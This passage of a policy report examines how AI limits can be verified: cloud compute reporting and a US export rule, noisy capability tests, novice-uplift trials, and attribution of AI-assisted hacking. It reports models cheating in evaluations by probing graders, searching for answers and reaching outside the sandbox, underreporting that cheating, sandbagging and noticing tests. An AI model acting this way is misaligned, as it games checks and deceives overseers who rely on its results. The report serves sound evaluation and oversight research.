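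The scheme works least well when separate sites train almost independently. For a model with 100 billion weights stored in two bytes each, a full exchange of weights is 200 gigabytes, so a run exchanging them after each of 100,000 steps would send 20 million gigabytes. Seferis and Fist would set the limit for data exchange a few orders of magnitude lower. A limit a thousand times lower, for example, would be 20,000 gigabytes.

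The low-communication training methods that Seferis and Fist discuss reduce the traffic about 500-fold, to 40 terabytes in this example. That is still above the limit, but over six weeks it averages only 11 megabytes a second, and a lawful customer who copies data between sites could easily send as much. They answer that training normally exchanges nothing with the outside world, and that the transfers would happen at regular intervals. They note that the experiments used only 32 chips and models with at most a billion weights. They concede that their scheme would fail if frontier models could be trained with almost no exchange between sites.

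Seferis and Fist did not test the scheme on real jobs. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, and that all of them identify their customers and share reports. This is plausible for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP but much less so for runs of 10²⁴, because any provider with 1,000 H100s could host one in a month. The scheme also adds up each customer's jobs separately, so it can miss a run divided among several companies unless the providers know that the companies have the same owner.

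### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has made customer identification part of its export controls. American rules prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but the companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of export controls, issued a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

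A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For an H100 in the 16-bit format, this is

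989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit format gives the same result, because the chip is twice as fast with numbers half as long. Exceeding the limit takes 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The limit applies to the computing capacity a customer can use, so nobody has to establish how many operations the customer performed or whether it trained a model. The limit is also low, since at the speed assumed above, 758 H100s would need 38 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. They draw only about a megawatt, and satellites can reliably pick out only much larger sites, so BIS will have to rely mainly on records to enforce the limit.

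WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity that restricted companies receive across "linked data centers". These are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and a digital connection is enough to link them. Two linked sites that each provide 400 H100s to a Chinese company would together provide 12.7 million units, which exceeds the limit. If the sites belonged to unrelated providers, each provider would see only its own 400 chips and might not know that the customer was using both sites as one system. Seferis and Fist's shared reports would help in this case.

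An older control, which BIS says already covered some rentals, applies if a restricted company buys a building's capacity or uses more than half of it. A tenant using 40 per cent of a 70,000-chip site would fall below that threshold with 28,000 chips, about 37 times the new limit.

The new rule makes it risky for a data centre to withhold information. BIS expects suppliers to obtain the centre's own customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. As with guarded acceptance, doubtful cases count against the party under scrutiny. An honest data centre that has promised its customers secrecy may therefore lose access to chips. The presumption also doesn't help detect records that are complete but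 false.

The supplier and the data centre also have to check who the customer's models are for, because the rule covers customers elsewhere who train models for a restricted company or provide models to it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation when it begins to provide such access, even if its chips arrived long before.

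The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. WilmerHale also considers it unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers that Congress has not passed. One argument against restricting rentals at all is that unregulated cloud access lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If those companies moved their work to undeclared sites, verifiers would have to go back to searching for buildings.

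Fedasiuk calls the rule a major step but says its effect will depend on enforcement. Governments could catch false records more easily by collecting records from more than one source. The rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent anywhere in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or monthly reports to BIS if the recipient is American. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A centre that declared too few chips would then have to explain its high power use.

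## How can a capability threshold be checked when test scores are noisy?

A verifier has to test a model to check a limit on what it can do, but the score also depends on the choice of tasks, the marking and the testers' effort. The large AI developers have had the most practice with such tests, because their own safety frameworks commit them to extra safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold.

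### From a sentence to a pass mark

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish when given only a general goal.

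To turn these conditions into a test, someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened". They also have to build tasks that stand in for real targets, set the tools and time the model gets, and choose the score that counts as crossing the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests, which appear in the system cards OpenAI publishes with its models. A developer could therefore make the threshold harder to cross by changing the tests, without changing the written threshold.

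In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model's help. Anthropic judged that the risk would be acceptable if the model multiplied their scores by up to 2.8, and significantly higher if it multiplied them by 5 or more. The result was 2.53, but Anthropic still could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

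As of 2025, Google DeepMind's framework sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level, so that a test gives a warning before a model reaches that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks that year, though the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level. These margins work like the guard bands described earlier. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for safety margins, according to Apollo Research (2026).

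### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the pass mark is 70 per cent, and a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, or 60 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, the standard error of the score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

If a model succeeds on 60 per cent of 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±14 points. The model's true success rate could be from 46 to 74 per cent, so it may be above the pass mark. Reducing the margin to ±5 points would take about 370 tasks. Running the same 50 tasks many times would average out chance variation on each task, but the model could still score differently on other tasks of the same kind.

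Realistic simulations of cyberattacks take hours, so testers often run them only a few times. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the model completed an attack on one simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and on another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of 26 to 88 per cent, and three in ten with 7 to 65 per cent, so the results do not establish that the second network is harder for the model.

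A test that a model almost always passes can put a lower limit on its ability but not an upper one. AISI also measures the length, in human working time, of the tasks a model can complete. Shah notes that the recent models succeeded so often on the short tasks that the upper error bounds were very large.

### Wrong marks and familiar tasks

Adding more tasks reduces sampling error but does not correct for runs wrongly marked as successes. In a typical AISI cyber test, the model must find a hidden string of letters and numbers by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating tried it in some runs. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the marking software for the answer. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran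 code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems.

A model that cheats this way scores higher than its hacking ability warrants. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and knows of no cheating that has inflated those results. This review is slow, but it has no easy substitute because models are unreliable at reporting their own cheating. When AISI asked them about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI adds that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, which also tests AI models.

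A score can also be too high because the model was trained on the tasks or similar ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Prior training on the tasks may not explain the whole difference, since the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

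Better evidence comes from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with tests and training data. It extended GDPval, a public set of professional tasks, with tasks it kept private.

| Model | Score on the public tasks | Score on Mercor's extended version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
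| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 went from last to first on the new tasks. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are unreliable, but this change is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Harder tasks would lower all five scores but probably leave their order much the same. In a test for a dangerous ability, familiar tasks tend to produce false alarms, because they make the model appear more capable than it is on new problems.

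### Too little effort by the testers

Weak elicitation can hide the fact that a model has crossed a threshold. To compare models on equal terms, AISI limited each attempt at its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens. In other experiments it has allowed up to 100 million, and found that recent models gain the most from a larger allowance. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, its median run took 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is 29 times the 2.5 million limit, so a tester who had kept to that limit would probably have recorded only failures.

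Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, and OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a tester left these safeguards on and counted each refusal as a failure, a very capable model could score close to zero. AISI therefore tests with the safeguards disabled. The result shows what someone could do with the model after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights, which is what a capability threshold is about.

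### Models that hold back, and models that notice the test

A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found that models can do this when instructed to. AISI had no evidence of any model doing so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026).

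That month, AISI also published an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained several models, some of which hid their ability, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Training a model on correct answers to the test usually restored a hidden ability, but it could also raise the score of a model that had not been sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This matters less to a verifier who only wants to know what the model can do, because the score after training is the one to compare with the threshold.

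A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognise them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it respects a restriction, so the finding does not mean that Mythos hid any abilities. The figure also covers only tests, and does not show how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work.

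Anthropic's investigators looked for the effect of such suspicions with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from an automated audit of behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

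It is not obvious whether noisy tests make models look better or worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison of tests with real use for models that think a lot about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. This suggests that such scores remain useful for ranking models even when the absolute figures are wrong, but a threshold depends on the absolute figure.

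*Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, reports that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. AISI's cheating study showed that models can leave such behavior out of that reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

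### Why absence is harder to show

One genuine success proves that a model has an ability. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers allowed too few tokens or used poor tools, or that the model held back. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the findings from its December 2026 test as "a floor, not a ceiling".

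Even with perfect elicitation, a model that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. A 1 per cent rate can still matter to an attacker who can keep trying. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs in AISI's test, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000 and have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

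Laboratories therefore usually argue that the model still lacks something it would need to cause the harm, and seldom rely on a low score alone. Anthropic made this case for Mythos 5.2 and CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's critical review of the model's system card, quotes the evidence. Each of 32 participants used the model on a research scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals, and 27 said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

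thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold but asks what result would have put it above. That is a fair objection, because a reader who doesn't know the pass mark can't tell how close the model came. The argument also depends on the missing ability staying missing. A user with good scientific judgement might supply what the model lacks, and a series of slightly better models could each look much like the last until one of them is over the line.

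### A clear result on a hardened network

AISI's test of December 2026 produced an unusually clear result. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a research company's computer network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Testers had planted a route for the model to find in earlier simulations, but not in Zero Energy. The models started on a computer with access to the network but no login details, and had to recover the coded password of the administrator of the research division's systems. AISI gave them this objective but no hints.

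Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so chance cannot explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had no internet access to look up a solution, and they had no standard solution to remember because no route had been planted in the simulation. Better elicitation could only have strengthened the result.

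The conditions favoured the attacker. A mistake in the router's settings let the models create connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers AISI had meant them to break into first. AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder. Unlike most company networks, this one was small and had no cloud services. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, though he thought the newest models could possibly compromise some British company networks on their own.

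Deciding whether the models meet OpenAI's written threshold therefore still takes some judgement. A test on a single simulated network cannot show that a model can attack "many" real critical systems. The other condition fits better, because the models received only a goal and devised new techniques to reach it, but they did not start where an outside attacker would. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical, and OpenAI said it could not rule this out. AISI thinks the behaviour it saw supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*.

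*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the same model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on Irregular's individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52 per cent and Sol scored 51. Zero Energy had no security team to evade, so it mostly tested the skills that had improved. AISI's result is strong evidence of a large advance in breaking into systems, but much weaker evidence about attacks on a network that people are actively defending.

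### A disputed call on AI research

It is harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold when the estimate is close to it, as Anthropic's decision on another threshold shows. Autonomy Threat Model 2 concerns how much a model speeds up AI research compared with the pace of past progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argues that, after METR's report, Anthropic could not confidently place the model below the threshold.

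The estimate was for a newer internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2, and not for Mythos 5.2 itself. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos's own model family that was better at AI research than the released one. Anthropic therefore has some grounds to argue that Mythos 5.2 has a smaller effect. But if the threshold were a doubling of the pace, the central estimate of 1.9 would be just below it and the upper estimate well above it. An estimate this uncertain does not prove that the model crossed the threshold, but it gives little support to a confident claim that it did not.

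The two cases also rely on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check whether a model has produced the right password code, but nobody can directly observe how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI.

### When two good tests disagree

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on the choice of test, even if every score is accurate. In a hypothetical example, two models, A and B, tie on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. When researchers give both models tasks from their own work and grade the results by hand, A averages 60 per cent and B averages 80. Neither model does any of the tasks as well as the researchers' employer expects of its staff.

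Suppose a law imposed duties on any model that can "do the work of a professional researcher". A regulator who used the index would have to treat the two models alike. A regulator who used the hand-graded tasks with a pass mark of 75 per cent would impose the duties on B and exempt A. If the pass mark were the employer's standard for its own staff, both models would be exempt. Each test is a reasonable reading of the law, and A might well score higher than B on another employer's tasks.

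The three tests measure different things, so running more tasks would not settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. The regulator would have to specify the kind of work, the grading standard and the pass mark before seeing any scores, or each developer could argue for the test that its model fails. The tasks should stay secret because later models may otherwise be trained on them.

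## How can AI's added effect be separated from what would have happened anyway?

Several capability thresholds concern a change that a model causes, such as the uplift it gives a novice or the speed it adds to research. A test score shows what the model can do, but the change has to be measured against a background of what would have happened without the model. Nobody can observe that background, so a verifier needs a stand-in, such as a control group, or a trend or incident count from before the model.

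### Which world to compare with

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all define thresholds by AI's added effect, but they use different baselines. For biology, OpenAI's "High" threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" for a novice who wants to create a known threat. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts additional harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel weapons, which a model reaches if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. The baseline is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and has no stated baseline.

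A fixed baseline catches gradual change. If developers compared each model only with the one before, ten models that each raised a novice's chances by 10 per cent would all look harmless, although together they would multiply those chances by 2.6. But a fixed baseline gets harder to reproduce every year. Search engines now answer questions with AI, and nearly all students have used a chatbot, so a control group with ordinary web access no longer matches the conditions of 2021.

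Google also uses a moving baseline when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That is reasonable for one release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

In July 2026 Helen King of Google DeepMind said that the company's models had not reached a critical level in biology, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She cited tests that Google runs during development. A verifier checking her claim would need to know what those tests compare the models with. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is revising its framework, so the framework's wording may change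 soon.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The same novice can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without a model. A randomised trial instead recruits many people and randomly gives some of them the model. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in their access to AI, so the control group's results measure what would have happened anyway. Graders could only estimate this in Anthropic's study of Mythos 5.2.

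*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet alone, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

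The five tasks together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

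Other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant. But that is one significant result among several comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that randomisation created.

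The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but the same people appear at step after step, so these are not 22 independent pieces of evidence. Under a model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, calls the overall result a positive trend, which seems fair.

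### What the null result excludes

A trial's power is its detection rate for an effect of a given size. To have 90 per cent power with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, each group needs roughly

n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 8.6 is (1.645 + 1.282)². The first number in the brackets sets the false-alarm rate and the second limits missed effects to 10 per cent.

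| Where the rates come from | Without AI | With AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | About 72 |
| Forecasts collected for the trial | 12% | 27% | About 115 |
| Actual control group, if AI doubled its rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | About 350 |
| Actual control group, if AI raised its rate 1.4-fold | 6.6% | 9.2% | About 1,800 |

The trial was large enough as planned, but the tasks turned out much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

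So a regulator can learn very little here from "no significant difference" and more from the interval. The data are compatible with a doubling or a halving, but are hard to reconcile with a fivefold uplift. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is just below the multiple of 2.8 that Anthropic had accepted for Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic was scoring written plans, which are much easier to produce than working laboratory samples.

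A harder task would have ruled out even fewer values of the ratio. If nobody in either group had succeeded, the data would have set no upper limit on it. This is awkward for regulators because nearly every novice fails at the tasks closest to building a real weapon.

The result also applies only to the people and models in the trial. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and they already did far better on test questions than their users did in the lab. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

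Trials on a computer are cheaper and suit the models better, since a novice can paste a written question into a chatbot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people without a scientific background answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. Another 47 people, with scientific training and some programming experience, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Ten people can produce hundreds of answers, enough to measure their own performance precisely, but so small a group limits what the trial can show about novices in general.

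None of this bears directly on Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Uplift in a laboratory also doesn't translate one for one into danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters who imagined a repeat of the trial with a fivefold uplift associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, a judgement about a chain of events that no trial can reproduce.

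### Has the pace of AI research changed?

Thresholds for AI research use the past speed of progress as the baseline. Google's is met when using a model results in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is met when a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. Anthropic's is "double the rate of progress", measured against both the rate it would expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

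There is only one AI industry, so there is no control group, and recent progress has to be compared with the earlier trend instead. A convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record at that time with a score of 169, until Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that this beat the earlier trend.

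A five-point jump between two records set two months apart would not show that the pace had changed if individual models typically score 2 points above or below the trend. The jump is equivalent to 30 points a year, more than double the old pace, but the old pace already predicts 2.3 of the five points, which leaves an excess of 2.7. The scatter of the two models combines to 2 × √2, or about 2.83 points, so the critical level for the excess is 1.645 × 2.83, or about 4.7. The excess is well below that level, so the jump is within ordinary variation.

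Calculating the pace on the day of a new record also gives a high figure, because a record stays flat until a better model appears and then jumps. If no model beats 174 for another four months, the same five points will have taken six months, which is 10 a year and below the old trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 about a week later, which makes it less likely that the jump came from an error in one model's score, but doesn't show that the next five points will come as fast.

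A proper test for a break in trend fits one slope to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The uncertainty of the new slope is

s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the scatter of the models around the trend, t is each model's release date in years and t̄ is the average date. With four models spread evenly over six months and the same scatter of 2 points, this is 5.4 points a year. The detection limit for a change of pace is then about 18 points a year, assuming the old slope is well known. A doubling would add only 14, so the test would catch it most of the time but not reliably. With seven models over a full year, the detection limit falls to about 7.5, and a doubling would be plain. The analyst has to choose the date in advance, because trying every month in turn produces false alarms.

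A regulator who can wait a year could probably detect a doubling in the pace of progress, but explaining it is harder. Anthropic counts a doubling only if it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain, so double the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. A company that increased its compute 27-fold while its algorithms improved at the usual rate would reach the same 81-fold gain with no help from AI. However, "plausible" is a low standard of proof, so doubt about the cause counts towards finding the threshold crossed.

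The baseline may also include some of the speed-up from AI, because researchers were already using AI during the two years behind the 14-point figure. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy partly avoided this problem by using 2018 to 2024 as the comparison period. A single company's trend can also mislead if the company is catching up with a rival. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suggests that this may partly explain the recent change in Anthropic's line on the index, since Anthropic used to trail OpenAI. A company that copies a rival's methods can improve faster for a while even if the frontier moves at its old speed.

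Nobody knows whether a rise from 160 to 174 index points is as large an advance as a rise from 130 to 144, and progress that forms a straight line on one scale can curve upwards on another. A law that relied on a doubling would therefore have to specify the scale as well as the number.

### More code, fewer extra products

The size of a speed-up can depend heavily on which stage of the work is measured. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

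These figures need not conflict. An increase of 180 per cent makes coding 2.8 times as fast. If coding is 36 per cent of the work behind a release and nothing else speeds up, the time per release falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, and releases rise by 30 per cent. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking it, sets the pace. That is only one possible explanation, and the study's figures could also reflect many small changes that never amounted to a product. But a threshold of "twice the output" would be crossed on one of these measures and missed by a wide margin on the other.

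AI research has similar bottlenecks, because experiments have to wait for chips however quickly someone writes the code. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its threshold refers to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is closer to a measure of productivity. It compares the model's effect to that of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their situation in 2024.

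None of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reached that level in July 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra did in November, according to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that thezvi quotes. The tests included finding out why past experiments at OpenAI had failed, writing faster code for its chips and cutting the time needed to train a small model. They measure what the model does by itself, and none compares researchers who have the model with researchers who don't. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

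An outside verifier has to rely on OpenAI's own account of that experience, and the other two frameworks also depend on the developer's account. Google plans to judge whether AI is accelerating its research by using information about its own progress that only Google holds. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that confidently ruling out its research threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A developer could make these assessments less subjective by randomly assigning which research tasks staff do with AI and which without, and giving the records to an auditor. This would measure the speed of single tasks well, but not the pace of the whole field.

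### The break-ins of autumn 2026

Attribution also matters after harm occurs. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

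Nobody needs a statistical test to see the Japanese excess. The spring rate was at most about 6.6 reports a day and the October rate was 52, roughly eight times as many. If everything above the old rate were due to AI, AI would account for

1 − 1/8 ≈ 87 per cent

of the October reports. This is a ceiling on the excess and does not identify AI as its cause. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count itself would look the same if criminals had found a flaw in one widely used program, or broken into one supplier whose 300 customers each had to file a report. News coverage may also have prompted companies to look for breaches, and to report ones that they would once have missed.

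The British evidence is more direct because it concerns how the attackers worked. They paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Investigators can learn such details from tools left on a victim's machines or from the pace of an attack. If the attacker used a commercial model, the developer's logs can also help, though they may lead only to the reseller if the access was resold. If the attacker ran an open model on their own computer, no one else has such logs.

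An attacker who used AI might have succeeded without it, so proof of AI use does not establish that AI caused the breach. The National Cyber Security Centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. If so, AI mainly increases the number of attacks, and investigators could examine each one without finding anything that a person could not have done. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity allows for this by covering models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks.

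To separate AI's effect from other causes, a regulator could compare breaches that AI makes easier with breaches it hardly affects, such as lost laptops. If reports of lost laptops rose by half while hacking reports rose eightfold over the same months, better reporting would explain a factor of about 1.5, leaving a factor of about 5.3 to explain. Grouping reports by the flaw or supplier involved would show how much of that came from a few large incidents. If the remaining rise was spread over many unrelated flaws and was steepest for the kinds of attack that cheap models carry out well, AI would be the most likely explanation. The published totals do not allow either analysis. They show a large rise in Japan, and AI is a plausible cause, but its share of the rise is unknown.

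## Can limits on what deployed models produce be checked?

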